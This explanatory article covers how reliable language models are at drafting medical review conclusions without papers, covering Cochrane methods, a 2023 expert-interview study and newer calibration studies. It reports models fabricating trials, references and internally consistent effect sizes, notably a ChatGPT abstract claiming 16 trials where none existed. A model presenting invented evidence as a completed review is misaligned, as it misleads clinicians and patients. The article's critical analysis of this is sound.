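# How reliable are large language models at writing medical evidence conclusions without source papers?

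## What a medical evidence conclusion contains, and what a model has to work from without papers

A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question, using a method fixed in advance. In medicine, the question is usually whether a treatment works. The review ends with a short conclusion for people who have to make decisions but will not read the trials themselves, such as clinicians, patients and the panels that write treatment guidelines.

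A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can produce a paragraph in the same form within seconds from the question alone. It is working closed-book when it has no papers or search tool and answers only from what it learned in training. The paragraph may well be right, but there may be no evidence behind it that anyone can inspect, even if it matches word for word a conclusion that reviewers based on forty trials.

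### How reviewers reach a conclusion

Cochrane is the best-known producer of systematic reviews, and most of the experiments that compare models with experts treat its reviews as the correct answers. It is a not-for-profit network of researchers, clinicians and patients, founded in 1993. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) report in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's methods handbook, that the network had 11,000 members by 2023 and that the World Health Organization has used dozens of its reviews as the basis for guidelines on malaria and breastfeeding.

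A review starts from a question with four parts, which reviewers abbreviate to PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. An invented example is "In adults in hospital with pneumonia (population), does adding drug A to usual care (intervention), compared with usual care alone (comparison), reduce deaths within 30 days (outcome)?" Changing one part may change the answer. For example, a drug may work better than a placebo but no better than the older drug that most patients already take.

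Before looking for studies, the team publishes a protocol describing how it will conduct the review. This is meant to limit bias, because what reviewers already know about the evidence can influence how they frame the question, which studies they include and which comparisons they analyse (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024, *Starting a review*). For example, someone who knows that the trials in older patients went badly could, with good intentions, restrict the review to younger ones. Cochrane also refuses reviews by a single author, so that at least two people independently select the studies, extract the data and rate the certainty of the evidence.

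The reviewers search several bibliographic databases and trial registers, ideally with no limit on language or publication status, because trials with disappointing results are more likely to stay unpublished. They screen the results against the eligibility rules in the protocol and record why they excluded any trials that nearly qualified. From the remaining trials they extract who took part, what each group received, how many people had the outcome and who paid for the work. They then judge the risk of bias, meaning the chance that a flaw in a trial pushed its result in one direction. For example, doctors may have been able to foresee which group the next patient would join, or researchers may have lost contact with a large share of the patients before the trial ended. If the trials are similar enough, the reviewers pool them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which the more informative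 trials count for more. Finally, they grade how much to trust the pooled result.

This process is slow and expensive, which makes automating it appealing. A Cochrane review usually takes two to three years, and a 2019 estimate put the cost of each systematic review at about 141,000 US dollars, according to Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *Large language model enhanced framework for systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. Reviewers also publish the exact search strategy, the lists of included and excluded studies, the counts from each trial and the reasons for each grade, so a reader who doubts a sentence in the conclusion can trace it back to the trials.

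The conclusion appears under the heading "Authors' Conclusions", in the abstract and again at the end of the full text. *Reporting the review*, the handbook chapter by Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026), divides it into implications for practice and implications for research. The implications for practice may rest only on data that the reviewers collected systematically, and they may not recommend how to use a treatment, since the right choice can differ between settings and patients. For the implications for research, the chapter discourages empty remarks such as "More research is needed". These constraints make the conclusion a usable reference answer, because an experimenter can compare a model's statement with one that experts had to back with data.

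### From a table of deaths to a hedged sentence

Suppose the search for trials of drug A turned up a single small one, with these invented results:

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A plus usual care | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Usual care alone | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The risk of death is 20/200 = 0.10 with drug A and 25/200 = 0.125 without it. The risk ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group:

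RR = 0.10 / 0.125 = 0.80

The risk ratio is one kind of effect size, a number for how much a treatment changes an outcome. A risk ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and 0.80 means the risk of death was a fifth lower in the treated group than in the comparison group. Reviewers also give the absolute difference, here 25 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (100 against 125), because the ratio alone doesn't show how common the outcome is. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a risk ratio of 0.75, which reduces a risk of 80% to 60% but a risk of 20% only to 15%.

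Forty-five deaths are not many, and a few more or fewer by chance would move the ratio a good deal. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, usually given at 95%. For a risk ratio, statisticians compute it on the logarithmic scale:

standard error of ln RR = √(1/20 − 1/200 + 1/25 − 1/200) = √0.08 ≈ 0.283

95% interval = exp(ln 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.283) ≈ 0.46 to 1.39

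So the data are consistent with a drug that halves deaths and with one that raises them by more than a third. The true uncertainty is even greater, because the calculation accounts only for the size of the trial and the number of deaths. As Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019) stress in *GRADE guidelines 26*, it leaves out flaws in the trials, differences between the trial patients and those in the question, and unpublished studies.

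Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence for each outcome using GRADE, a system that Cochrane and more than 100 other organisations have adopted. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from non-randomised studies generally ends up at low. Schünemann and colleagues list five reasons for lowering the rating: risk of bias, inconsistency between the trials, indirectness (the trials answered a somewhat different question), imprecision and publication bias. The table shows what each level means, following *Assessing certainty of evidence* from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), alongside wording that Santesso and colleagues recommend.

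| Certainty | What it means | Wording for a moderate reduction |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect very confidently lies close to the estimate | "reduces deaths" |
| Moderate | The true effect is likely close to the estimate, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces deaths" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "may reduce deaths" |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | "the evidence is very uncertain about the effect on deaths" |

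Assume the trial of drug A was well run. Its interval still reaches far below 0.75 and above 1.25, the rough limits that Schünemann and colleagues give for spotting imprecision, and 45 deaths fall a long way short of the 400 events that serve as a rule of thumb. A reviewer could reasonably take off two levels for imprecision, which leaves low certainty, and write:

> Adding drug A to usual care may reduce deaths within 30 days (risk ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.39; 25 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, from 68 fewer to 49 more; low-certainty evidence).

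Real reviews contain similar results. In a worked example in the same chapter, on probiotics for children taking antibiotics, four studies of 624 children older than five gave a risk ratio for diarrhoea of 0.81 (interval 0.53 to 1.21). The certainty was low, and the wording was "may decrease". In children under five, the risk ratio was 0.41 (0.29 to 0.55), the certainty was moderate, and the wording was "probably decreases".

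Readers do not always take these words as intended. When Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people, mostly specialists in review methods, some objected that "may" could equally mean "may or may not". Leaving the word out is worse, because the summary then presents as settled a result that the reviewers considered quite doubtful. This would happen if a summary of one review of ways to improve access to cataract surgery reported that waiving fees nearly doubled uptake (risk ratio 1.94) but omitted that the evidence was of low certainty.

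### No effect, or not enough evidence?

The interval for drug A contains 1, but that does not by itself show that the drug fails to reduce deaths. Cumpston and colleagues list confusing "no evidence of an effect" with "evidence of no effect" among the common mistakes of review authors. To claim that a treatment makes no difference, reviewers need an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter, in either direction.

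Suppose trials had instead enrolled 20,000 patients in each group and 2,500 had died in each. The risk ratio would be 1.00 with an interval of 0.95 to 1.05, or about 6 fewer to 6 more deaths per 1,000 patients. If clinicians agree that a difference of that size would not change what they do, this is evidence of no important effect, though they might not agree when the outcome is death. A trial of 400 patients is too small to provide such evidence. For some questions there are no trials, and reviewers can report only that.

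In practice, "little to no effect" and "not enough evidence" can be hard to separate. Santesso and colleagues want reviewers to describe the size of an effect from the central estimate and to account for the width of the interval in the certainty grade. For example, suppose a treatment improves quality of life by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3, and one point would matter to patients. They recommend saying that the treatment "may have little to no effect", although the interval includes both a benefit and a harm large enough to matter. A stricter reader would conclude that there is "not enough evidence". Several experiments with language models depend on this choice of verdict, and two competent reviewers might also have disagreed on some of the cases scored as errors.

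### What a model has when it has no papers

Language models learn mainly in a first stage called pretraining. The model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, which are billions or hundreds of billions of numbers, to improve the predictions. Further stages, which Shen and colleagues describe as fine-tuning on examples of particular tasks and then learning from human feedback, shape how it answers. The trained model consists of these parameters, with no library of documents attached. Given a question about drug A, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

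A model's parameters do hold medical knowledge. *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models* (Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2023) describes two early science models: Galactica, which Meta trained on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts, and BioMedLM, which was trained on 16 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Cochrane's abstracts are free online and appear in such indexes, so a model has probably seen many Authors' Conclusions in training, along with the trials behind them. The hope behind closed-book drafting, Yun and colleagues explain, is that a model could search the literature implicitly, by summarizing the relevant studies it saw in training.

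A model writing without papers consults no list of studies, applies no eligibility rules and extracts no counts. If its draft contains "risk ratio 0.80", the model did not get that figure by dividing 0.10 by 0.125. The figure may be the true value of a well-known result that the training text repeated many times, or it may just be a number of the sort that usually follows those words, and a reader can't tell which from the draft. Models that work through a problem in writing before they answer can do the division easily, but they would still need the counts of 20 and 25. Readers also can't trace any sentence to a source, and if they ask where a figure came from, the model generates its answer by the same process.

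An early and rather extreme example of a model inventing medical evidence came from Galactica in 2022. When prompted for an article on "The benefits of eating crushed glass", it described a human study that had never been run, in which a meal of glass lowered stomach acid more than a meal of wheat bran did. The text included an intervention, a comparison and an outcome.

People easily confuse closed-book drafting with two other ways of using a model. In the first, the user supplies the papers and the model summarises them. The model can still misread or omit things, but a reader can check each sentence against the paper. Yun and colleagues object that this leaves out much of the work, because someone must first search and screen the literature to decide which papers to supply. In the second, called retrieval, software finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Shen and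 colleagues explain a common version, in which the software turns each document into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and fetches the documents whose lists are closest to that of the question. The model can then cite these documents, but they may not include every eligible trial, and if they include the finished Cochrane review, the model may only paraphrase it.

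### Contradicted, unsupported, fabricated

"Hallucination" usually means plausible generated text that is false or has no basis, but the term covers different failures that a checker needs to distinguish. The reference here is the review of drug A, which says the drug "may reduce deaths".

"Drug A increases the risk of death" is a contradicted claim because it conflicts with the review. "The benefit was greatest in patients over 75" is an unsupported claim. The reviewers had no results by age, so the review neither confirms nor contradicts it. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. For example, a model might attribute its risk ratio to a 2019 trial and list authors, a journal and page numbers for an article that was never published. The claim attached to a fabricated reference can still be correct. A model can also cite a real paper for something the paper does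 not contain, and a search for the title will not catch this error.

Other cases depend on the scoring rule. "Drug A reduces deaths" has the same direction as the review but drops the "may", so one scorer will accept it and another will mark it as a contradiction. A Cochrane review used as the reference is current only up to the date of its last search, so a model trained on newer trials could contradict an old review and be right. The review's certainty ratings also involve judgement. NHMRC describes GRADE rating as a subjective process that two people should carry out separately and then discuss.

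## Review summaries written from a title alone, judged by 16 experts in 2023

The invented trial of eating crushed glass came from a public demonstration of Galactica that Meta opened in November 2022 and closed three days later. Meta had promoted the model as able to write literature reviews by itself, and it did well on the benchmarks of the time. *Galactica* (2022), Meta's paper on the model, reports a score of 20.4% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM. Scores like this don't measure whether the model's reviews are true.

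Tristan Greene, a reporter for The Next Web, got Meta's Galactica demo to write research papers on the benefits of crushed glass and posted about it on 17 November, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the developers announced a pause the same day but kept the models available to researchers who asked. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks later, had the same weakness, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* pointed out. It stayed online, however, and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

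Yun and colleagues thought the debate over Galactica had become too extreme, with some people expecting knowledge on demand and others calling the models useless or dangerous. They believed harm could be judged only for a particular task and particular readers. They chose medical systematic reviews, had three models write summaries from only the titles of Cochrane reviews, and asked people who produce such reviews what they thought.

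### Thirty-two titles, four prompts

On 23 February 2023, the team took the most recent Cochrane review in each of 37 medical topics, which left 32 titles after they removed duplicates. They prompted ChatGPT (13 February version) with "Give me a review on" followed by the title. For Galactica (6.7 billion parameters) and BioMedLM (2.7 billion), they entered the title as if it opened a paper and let the model continue. They entered each title into Galactica in two formats, because one produced in-text references more reliably. With four prompts per title, this produced 128 summaries.

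The team picked reviews that Cochrane had published or updated after the models' training ended, so that no model could have seen the finished version. But for the updated reviews, a model may have seen an earlier conclusion. The review of a supplement against diabetes in pregnancy first came out in 2015, and the one on dental problems in thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in 2019. The reviewers had also searched for trials into 2022, so a model could disagree with them just because it had never seen the newest trials.

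For the interviews, the team hand-picked six summaries that showed many of the typical features. They emailed 40 experts, and 16 agreed to take part: nine from the United States, three from Britain, two from Australia and one each from China and Greece. The experts included methodologists, professors, clinicians and journal editors, and half had contributed to more than 100 reviews. In March and April 2023, each expert spent about an hour reading and discussing three summaries. Two were drawn at random from the six, and a model had written the third from the title of a review the expert had recently worked on. The interviews used the project's website, *Large Language Models for Medical Systematic Reviews*, which then held only the summaries and an explanation of language models. The experts therefore had no Cochrane abstracts for comparison, and they could count on knowing the evidence only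 for the third summary.

### What the summaries contained

Before the interviews, the team sorted what they found in the 128 summaries into 11 features.

| Feature | Times found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or short text | 111 | An abstract on a breathing technique for cystic fibrosis that lists what the article covers and gives no findings |
| Contradiction, within the text or with the Cochrane abstract | 107 | Mindfulness has "shown positive effects" in students and junior doctors; Cochrane calls its effectiveness unconfirmed |
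| Numerical values | 103 | A risk ratio of 0.69 with an interval and a P value |
| Undesirable output (not a review, fake references, misspellings) | 63 | A convincing but untraceable paper on the bladder drug mirabegron |
| Citations and references | 33 | The beginning of a link to a European Medicines Agency press release |
| Agreement with the Cochrane abstract | 27 | Both report 22 trials, but with 1,503 patients in one and 3,393 in the other |
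| Dates | 25 | A database search "up to March 2021" |
| Names of people or journals | 23 | "Li G, Zhang Z, Zhang H, et al." |
| Irrelevant additions | 17 | Pancreas surgery in a summary about checking hospital patients' medicines |
| Repetition | 17 | The headings "Single visit" and "Multiple visits", over and over |
| Captions for figures or tables | 6 | A caption for a plot of survival after treatment |

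The numbers are counts of occurrences, and one summary could contain several, so the 107 contradictions may have come from fewer than 107 of the 128 summaries. Some of the features aren't errors. "Agreement" was also a loose category, as in the example with 22 trials, where the model got the number of trials right but the number of patients wrong by more than half.

Five of the six interview samples show how these features combine. The sixth was a ChatGPT abstract on stem cells for premature babies.

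ChatGPT's conclusion was fairly close to that of the Cochrane review *Antenatal dietary supplementation with myo‐inositol for preventing gestational diabetes* (2023). ChatGPT wrote that the supplement "may be effective" against diabetes in pregnancy and against preterm birth, and Cochrane also concluded that it may reduce both. ChatGPT described eight trials with 1,511 women and a risk ratio for diabetes of 0.69 (interval 0.52 to 0.92), while Cochrane had seven trials with 1,319 women and a risk ratio of 0.53 (0.31 to 0.90). ChatGPT's figures are consistent with each other, since its interval implies the P value it gave, about 0.01. It attributed them to a 2021 journal article by people who did not write the Cochrane review. It also left out the lower risk of high blood pressure disorders that Cochrane reported, and it did not grade the certainty of the evidence, which Cochrane rated low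 to very low.

Galactica imitated the procedure of a review in *Acupuncture for treating overactive bladder in adults* (2023). Two fictitious investigators, "Q.J." and "Y.Y.", independently screen 2,697 articles, and a third, "X.H.", also fictitious, settles disagreements. They read 69 articles in full, exclude 45 and keep 24, but the listed reasons for exclusion add up to 47. Cochrane's reviewers found 15 studies. The text describes a real scale that gives trials up to five points for good methods, but it counts a score of 1 or 2 as high quality. Of the 13 references, the team found three in PubMed and could not trace three others, despite their convincing titles and authors. The text breaks off before addressing whether acupuncture works, perhaps because the team had capped the length.

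Asked for a review of blood tests for a heart defect in premature babies, Galactica instead wrote the abstract of a single study. *Brain natriuretic peptide and N‐terminal brain natriuretic peptide* (2023) describes 34 babies, 17 with a significant defect and 17 without. Its percentages match whole numbers of babies (76.5% is 13 of 17, and 82.4% is 14 of 17), so checking the arithmetic would not expose a problem. It concludes that the tests "can be used as a diagnostic tool". Cochrane's reviewers, who had 34 studies, found low-certainty evidence of moderate accuracy and suggested that the tests may work best for choosing which babies should have a heart scan.

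BioMedLM's summary for the Cochrane review *Calcium and vitamin D for increasing bone mineral density in premenopausal women* (2023) contradicted both itself and the review. BioMedLM wrote that there was insufficient evidence that calcium helps bones, and in the next sentence that calcium had significantly improved bone density. It cited studies that do not seem to exist, including one with 238 women in groups of 123 and 116, which add up to 239. The review's seven trials do not support either supplement for healthy premenopausal women.

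Galactica's summary for *Treatment of dental and orthodontic complications in thalassaemia* (2023) contains almost no claims that could be contradicted. In under 100 words, it notes that patients often have dental problems and need care from several specialties, and announces a review of the treatments. Cochrane's reviewers had screened 37,242 titles and found one eligible trial, with 29 participants. One of the experts, an epidemiologist, thought that probably none of Galactica's statements was wrong, but that they contained little information. A checker who counted only false statements would rate this summary above the one on myo-inositol, although it has no information about treatment for a clinician to use.

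### Convincing at first glance, impossible to trace

All 16 experts found at least some of the summaries basically indistinguishable from real reviews at first glance. They knew that models had written the texts, so this was an impression rather than the result of a blind test. They also all agreed that the models were not ready to produce systematic reviews directly, mainly because the results were hard to verify.

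One guideline developer wanted to be able to trace a figure back to its trial, as in a real review. When the models did supply references, the experts often could not find them. A professor who read a summary on the topic of their own review said that the model had "found evidence that we did not find" and had drawn conclusions that the reviewers had not. Experts on other topics may not notice such differences. The epidemiologist who had read the thalassaemia summary said that without specialist knowledge of a disease or treatment, "I would not know whether it is right or wrong."

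Nearly all of the experts said some summaries lacked key information, for instance because they covered only the background or one or two studies. Eight found them too vague about treatments or outcomes. Experts also complained that the models did not assess the risk of bias. Several objected to strong conclusions made without evidence and feared that readers would trust them because the prose sounded scientific.

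Eleven of the 16 experts worried about members of the public asking a model for the evidence directly, and ten worried about misleading conclusions more generally. One researcher pointed out that attaching a correct number to the wrong outcome would be enough to mislead. A journal editor was concerned about accountability, because editors ask authors to correct errors found in published papers, and the editor could not see how that would work for a text with no human author. Four experts expected more bad reviews, since models learn from published papers, many of which use mediocre methods. A clinician called one summary, which was full of P values and "optimal" cut-offs, "a good example of the current regrettable practices in medical publishing."

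### The case for a first draft

About half of the experts nevertheless thought that a model could usefully write the first draft of a review. They argued that reviews go through many drafts anyway, so having a rough one on the first day saves time even if the authors rewrite most of it. One senior researcher expected to say "probably a lot more" in some sections but still called such a draft helpful to build on. Nine experts valued the structure a draft provides, such as section headings, especially for people writing their first review. Others mentioned the benefit to authors writing in English as a second language.

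Drafts written from a title alone can help with the form of a review. Reviews follow strict conventions, which the models had learned well, and an experienced author can see at once whether a heading belongs. One senior researcher liked Galactica's introduction on acupuncture as a template, and it is useful to a beginner even though the review it introduces never took place. The findings are harder to check. To verify a risk ratio given without a source, an author would have to find the trials and pool them, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. One professor said in the interviews that verifying every number might take so long that nothing was gained.

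Autocompletion falls somewhere in between. The senior researcher imagined typing the heading "Study Selection" and having the software fill in that the authors had screened the articles independently. That would help people report their methods fully, but someone in a hurry could leave the sentence in when it wasn't true.

Many of the other uses the experts suggested gave the model source material, such as turning a finished 70-page review into a summary for the public, describing the results of a completed analysis, or extracting data from papers for a human to check. Some of this has since happened. In *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, Price (2025) reports, citing *Nature*, that in June 2025 developers used language models for two laborious steps of the review process and reproduced 12 Cochrane reviews in two days.

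### How far the findings reach

Yun and colleagues state that they did not set out to evaluate the models, and they did not measure how often summaries were wrong. The interviews can't be used to estimate this either, because each expert saw at most three texts and the team chose the six samples for the features they displayed. Sixteen interviews are enough to find out what kinds of problems experts notice, though more interviews might have revealed others.

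The models are also long out of date. Even in 2022, the version of Galactica that the team used was far from the largest. Meta AI's *Galactica 120B* (2022) lists versions with up to 120 billion parameters, about 18 times as many. Galactica and BioMedLM produced 96 of the 128 summaries, and some of their failures came from how they worked. A model that continues a document from its title may well write a report of a single study instead of a review, because papers of many kinds begin with a title. The repeated headings and abrupt endings are likewise poor evidence about a 2026 chatbot. The invented sources and missing certainty grades deserve more attention, because they also occurred in the fluent text of ChatGPT, the most capable of the three models.

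The team kept the prompts simple because it expected most clinicians to type something similar. It did not ask for the certainty of the evidence or tell the models to leave out numbers they could not support. Better instructions might have removed some of the faults, but the models would still have had no papers to cite.

### What a proper test should measure

The team used the interviews to draw up criteria for testing models on this task. A summary should be accurate, make clear where its statements come from, and cover the relevant studies comprehensively. It should be readable, clearly structured, and specific about details such as the four PICO parts. Its wording should match the strength of the evidence, with no definitive conclusions from low-certainty studies.

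The paper does not turn these criteria into scores or say how to weigh them, and the samples show that they can conflict. The thalassaemia summary is readable and probably accurate but leaves out all the evidence, while the myo-inositol summary gives specifics that nobody can trace to a source. Later experimenters measured accuracy and coverage by breaking conclusions into single facts and comparing them with the Cochrane text. Traceability is harder to achieve without papers. Four of the experts said they would trust a summary more if it listed its studies and they knew the text had really come from those studies, but a closed-book model can supply only the list.

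## Invented effect sizes: one drafted abstract checked number by number

The sixth text in Yun and colleagues' interviews was an abstract ChatGPT wrote in February 2023 about stem cells for brain injury in premature babies. It covers two injuries. Intraventricular haemorrhage is bleeding into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, usually within days of birth. Encephalopathy of prematurity is wider damage to the brain's white and grey matter, and it often leads to learning or behavioural problems and sometimes to cerebral palsy.

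ChatGPT wrote its text as the abstract of a systematic review and meta-analysis. It gave March 2021 as the date of the last search and reported 16 randomised trials with 1,153 infants, with most of the trials at high risk of bias. By its figures, stem cells made no significant difference to brain injury, deaths or adverse events, but cut the risk of cerebral palsy or developmental delay by 42% (risk ratio 0.58, interval 0.40 to 0.85). It concluded that the treatment is safe and may improve the children's long-term development.

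### No completed trials to pool

The title in the prompt came from a Cochrane review by Romantsik, Moreira and colleagues (2023), *Stem cell‐based interventions for the prevention and treatment of intraventricular haemorrhage*. They found no trials they could include and concluded that no evidence yet existed on the benefits or harms of these interventions.

They searched four databases and two trial registers in April 2022, a year after ChatGPT's supposed search, with no limits on date or language. After removing duplicates they had 604 references, and they examined 12 studies in full. Three were still under way and the other nine did not qualify. Five were not randomised, two concerned children with cerebral palsy, and in one the doctors put the cells into the babies' windpipes to protect their lungs. The investigators withdrew the last study before recruiting anyone.

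Four of the excluded studies reported results in premature babies. In the first, nine babies with severe haemorrhages received cells directly into the brain's ventricles. None died during the study, though five needed a shunt to drain fluid. In the second, nine babies received cells for their lungs, and one later died of an infection. In the third, 15 babies received their own cord blood, and all survived. In the fourth, five babies received their own cord blood and 15 received ordinary red cells. In total, 38 premature babies received cells, and the reviewers mention one death among them.

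ChatGPT's eligibility rules differed a little from Cochrane's, but hardly enough to account for 16 trials. Romantsik and colleagues accepted any type of stem cell and quasi-randomised trials, which allocate patients by a predictable rule such as date of birth. They were stricter about prevention trials, requiring babies born before 28 weeks. They date the first trial of one common type of stem cell for these haemorrhages to 2018, the study of nine babies described above. They thought their search was unlikely to have missed a relevant trial.

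### Figures that fit together

A reader without the Cochrane review might try checking the numbers against each other. Because statisticians compute the interval of a risk ratio on the logarithmic scale, the lower limit is the risk ratio divided by some factor k, and the upper limit is the risk ratio multiplied by the same k. The factor cancels when the two limits are multiplied:

lower × upper = (RR / k) × (RR × k) = RR², so RR = √(lower × upper)

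The risk ratio should therefore equal the geometric mean of the two limits, apart from rounding. For cerebral palsy or developmental delay, √(0.40 × 0.85) = √0.34 ≈ 0.58, which is the figure ChatGPT gave. Its other three results also match. The last two columns of the table show how much data would be needed to produce each interval.

| Outcome | ChatGPT's risk ratio (95% interval) | Geometric mean of the limits | Standard error of ln RR | Babies with the outcome, treated and control |
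|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage or encephalopathy | 0.92 (0.78 to 1.09) | 0.92 | 0.085 | 178 and 194 |
| Death | 0.92 (0.63 to 1.33) | 0.92 | 0.191 | 48 and 52 |
| Adverse events | 0.98 (0.79 to 1.21) | 0.98 | 0.109 | 129 and 132 |
| Cerebral palsy or developmental delay | 0.58 (0.40 to 0.85) | 0.58 | 0.192 | 39 and 67 |

ChatGPT is very unlikely to have matched all four geometric means by luck. Picking a two-decimal number at random from within each interval would match all four about once in 4.5 million attempts. But ChatGPT did not need any data on stem cells to match them. Medical papers contain many risk ratios with intervals, so a model trained to predict text could have learned how a ratio relates to the two ends of its interval, or reused all three numbers from a paper on another treatment. ChatGPT also correctly called the first three results non-significant and the fourth significant.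 Checks like these can catch a typing error or a clumsy forgery, but passing them is not evidence that the data exist.

### The deaths behind the interval

An interval also implies a certain amount of data, because more deaths make it narrower. The standard error for mortality follows from the two limits:

standard error of ln RR = (ln 1.33 − ln 0.63) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.191

The formula used earlier for drug A can now be run backwards. If deaths are rare, the terms for the size of each group hardly matter, and with d deaths in each group the squared standard error is about 2/d:

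2/d ≈ 0.191² ≈ 0.036, so d ≈ 55

Fewer deaths are needed if deaths are common. For instance, if half the babies died, 28 deaths among 55 babies in each group would give the same interval.

ChatGPT's total of 1,153 infants allows a more definite estimate of the number of deaths its interval implies. If the two groups were equal in size, the outcome was known for every baby, and the trials were pooled as if they were one, the interval would imply about 48 deaths among the treated babies and 52 among the others, or 100 in all. Romantsik and colleagues mention one death. The treated group would also have included about 576 babies, about 15 times as many as had received cells in the four studies with results.

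Even the trials under way in 2022 could not have produced these numbers. Their investigators planned to enrol 20, 22 and 200 babies, and only the two larger trials were randomised. If 9% of the 222 babies in the randomised trials died, there would be about 20 deaths. An even split between the groups would give a risk ratio of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 2.31.

A specialist might not find the implied rates suspicious. A death rate of 9% is believable, since Romantsik and colleagues put survival among extremely premature babies at up to 85% to 90%, and babies born later do better. The 12% rate of cerebral palsy or developmental delay among untreated children looks low, since according to the review, 50% to 75% of survivors of a haemorrhage develop cerebral palsy, cognitive impairment or enlarged ventricles. But perhaps only some of the trials followed the children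 for long enough to record these outcomes. If half of the untreated children in those trials were affected, 93 children in each group would be enough to produce ChatGPT's interval.

A reader who thinks about what the numbers mean can find two faults without any outside source. ChatGPT called the treatment safe, but its own interval for mortality extends to 1.33, which at these death rates would mean three more deaths per 100 babies. This confuses "no evidence of an effect" with "evidence of no effect". ChatGPT also used the occurrence of brain injury as the main outcome for prevention and treatment trials together, although babies in treatment trials already have the injury. Romantsik and colleagues had planned to count new injuries only in prevention trials. In trials of treatment for haemorrhage, they would have counted mild haemorrhages that became severe.

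### What newer models recall

One abstract can't show how often models invent effect sizes, and direct evidence on newer models is scarce. There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers asked models to recall the pooled effect sizes of medical reviews and scored the numbers, but several experiments on related tasks give some idea of what to expect.

In the closest study, *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) gave three models the registered plans of clinical trials without the results. For each comparison between two groups, the model had to estimate the difference in risk and give a 90% interval for the observed result. The test covered 878 comparisons from 655 trials with results posted in 2023 or later. The intervals should have contained the observed result 90% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 5's did so 70% of the time, and those of the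 smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B did so 58% to 63% of the time.

Sonnet 5's estimates were still much more accurate than always guessing the average effect from earlier trials, with 57% less squared error. They were off by 9.8 percentage points on average, while the real differences had a standard deviation of about 22 points. In the quarter of cases where its intervals were narrowest, the error was only 3.9 points, so interval width gave some indication of accuracy.

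Much of this accuracy had little to do with the particular treatment. When Koyun removed every field that identified the treatment, Sonnet 5's estimates still had 46% less error than the average guess. Haiku 4.5 could still name the type of drug from the remaining text in 45% of cases. Even so, a model can evidently make fairly accurate estimates by knowing what trials usually find for a given disease and outcome. This may also be how ChatGPT arrived at believable death rates for trials that did not exist.

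It is unclear how much of the models' performance came from having seen the results in training. Sonnet 5's training data ran to January 2026, so it may have seen any of the 878 comparisons. For Llama 3.1, Koyun could isolate 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. Llama's error fell by 1% on these and by 10% on the rest when it knew the treatment, but the samples were too small to tell whether the difference was real.

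A more direct test of memory comes from social science. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the references and main claims of 180 published papers. They asked for each paper's main statistical result and told the model to report only what it knew. It reported knowing 14 of the papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 standard deviations of the published one, a margin conventionally considered a small effect. When the same model had the papers and could analyse the data, it came within that margin for half of the 169 studies where it produced a usable result.

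The zero may be based on only a few numbers, because the model could answer "unknown". Famous medical trials probably also appear more often in training text than the average psychology paper. On the positive side, Opus 4.7 did not claim to know the other 166 papers. The prompt for the stem cell abstract did not tell ChatGPT to hold back, so we can't tell from these two cases whether the newer model or the stricter prompt made the difference.

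Models also give intervals that are too narrow on questions unrelated to trials. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, gave several models rough estimation problems and found that their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of people with a disease. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but longer reasoning did not consistently help, and the models performed poorly on specialised health data.

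Both teams corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which widens them according to how far the model missed on questions with known answers. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question has no such set of answers. The intervals in these experiments also expressed the models' own uncertainty. ChatGPT instead presented its intervals as the result of 16 trials, so a reader would have even less reason to widen them.

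Numbers from a model's memory can be useful if researchers then correct them with real data. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) used Llama 3.3 to propose priors for the rate of adverse events in clinical trials. A prior is a starting estimate, with a stated uncertainty, that researchers update with trial data. Analyses that used the model's priors and 80% of the data did as well as or better than a conventional meta-analytic approach that used all of it. In the stem cell case, there were no trial data for updating the figure of 0.58.

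### Why a false number can mislead more than a vague sentence

ChatGPT began by writing that stem cells "have emerged as a potential therapy", which is vague but true. Romantsik and colleagues express much the same hope. A clinician who reads only that sentence learns little but still knows that the question is open, whereas a risk ratio of 0.58 from 16 trials could lead them to think it has been answered.

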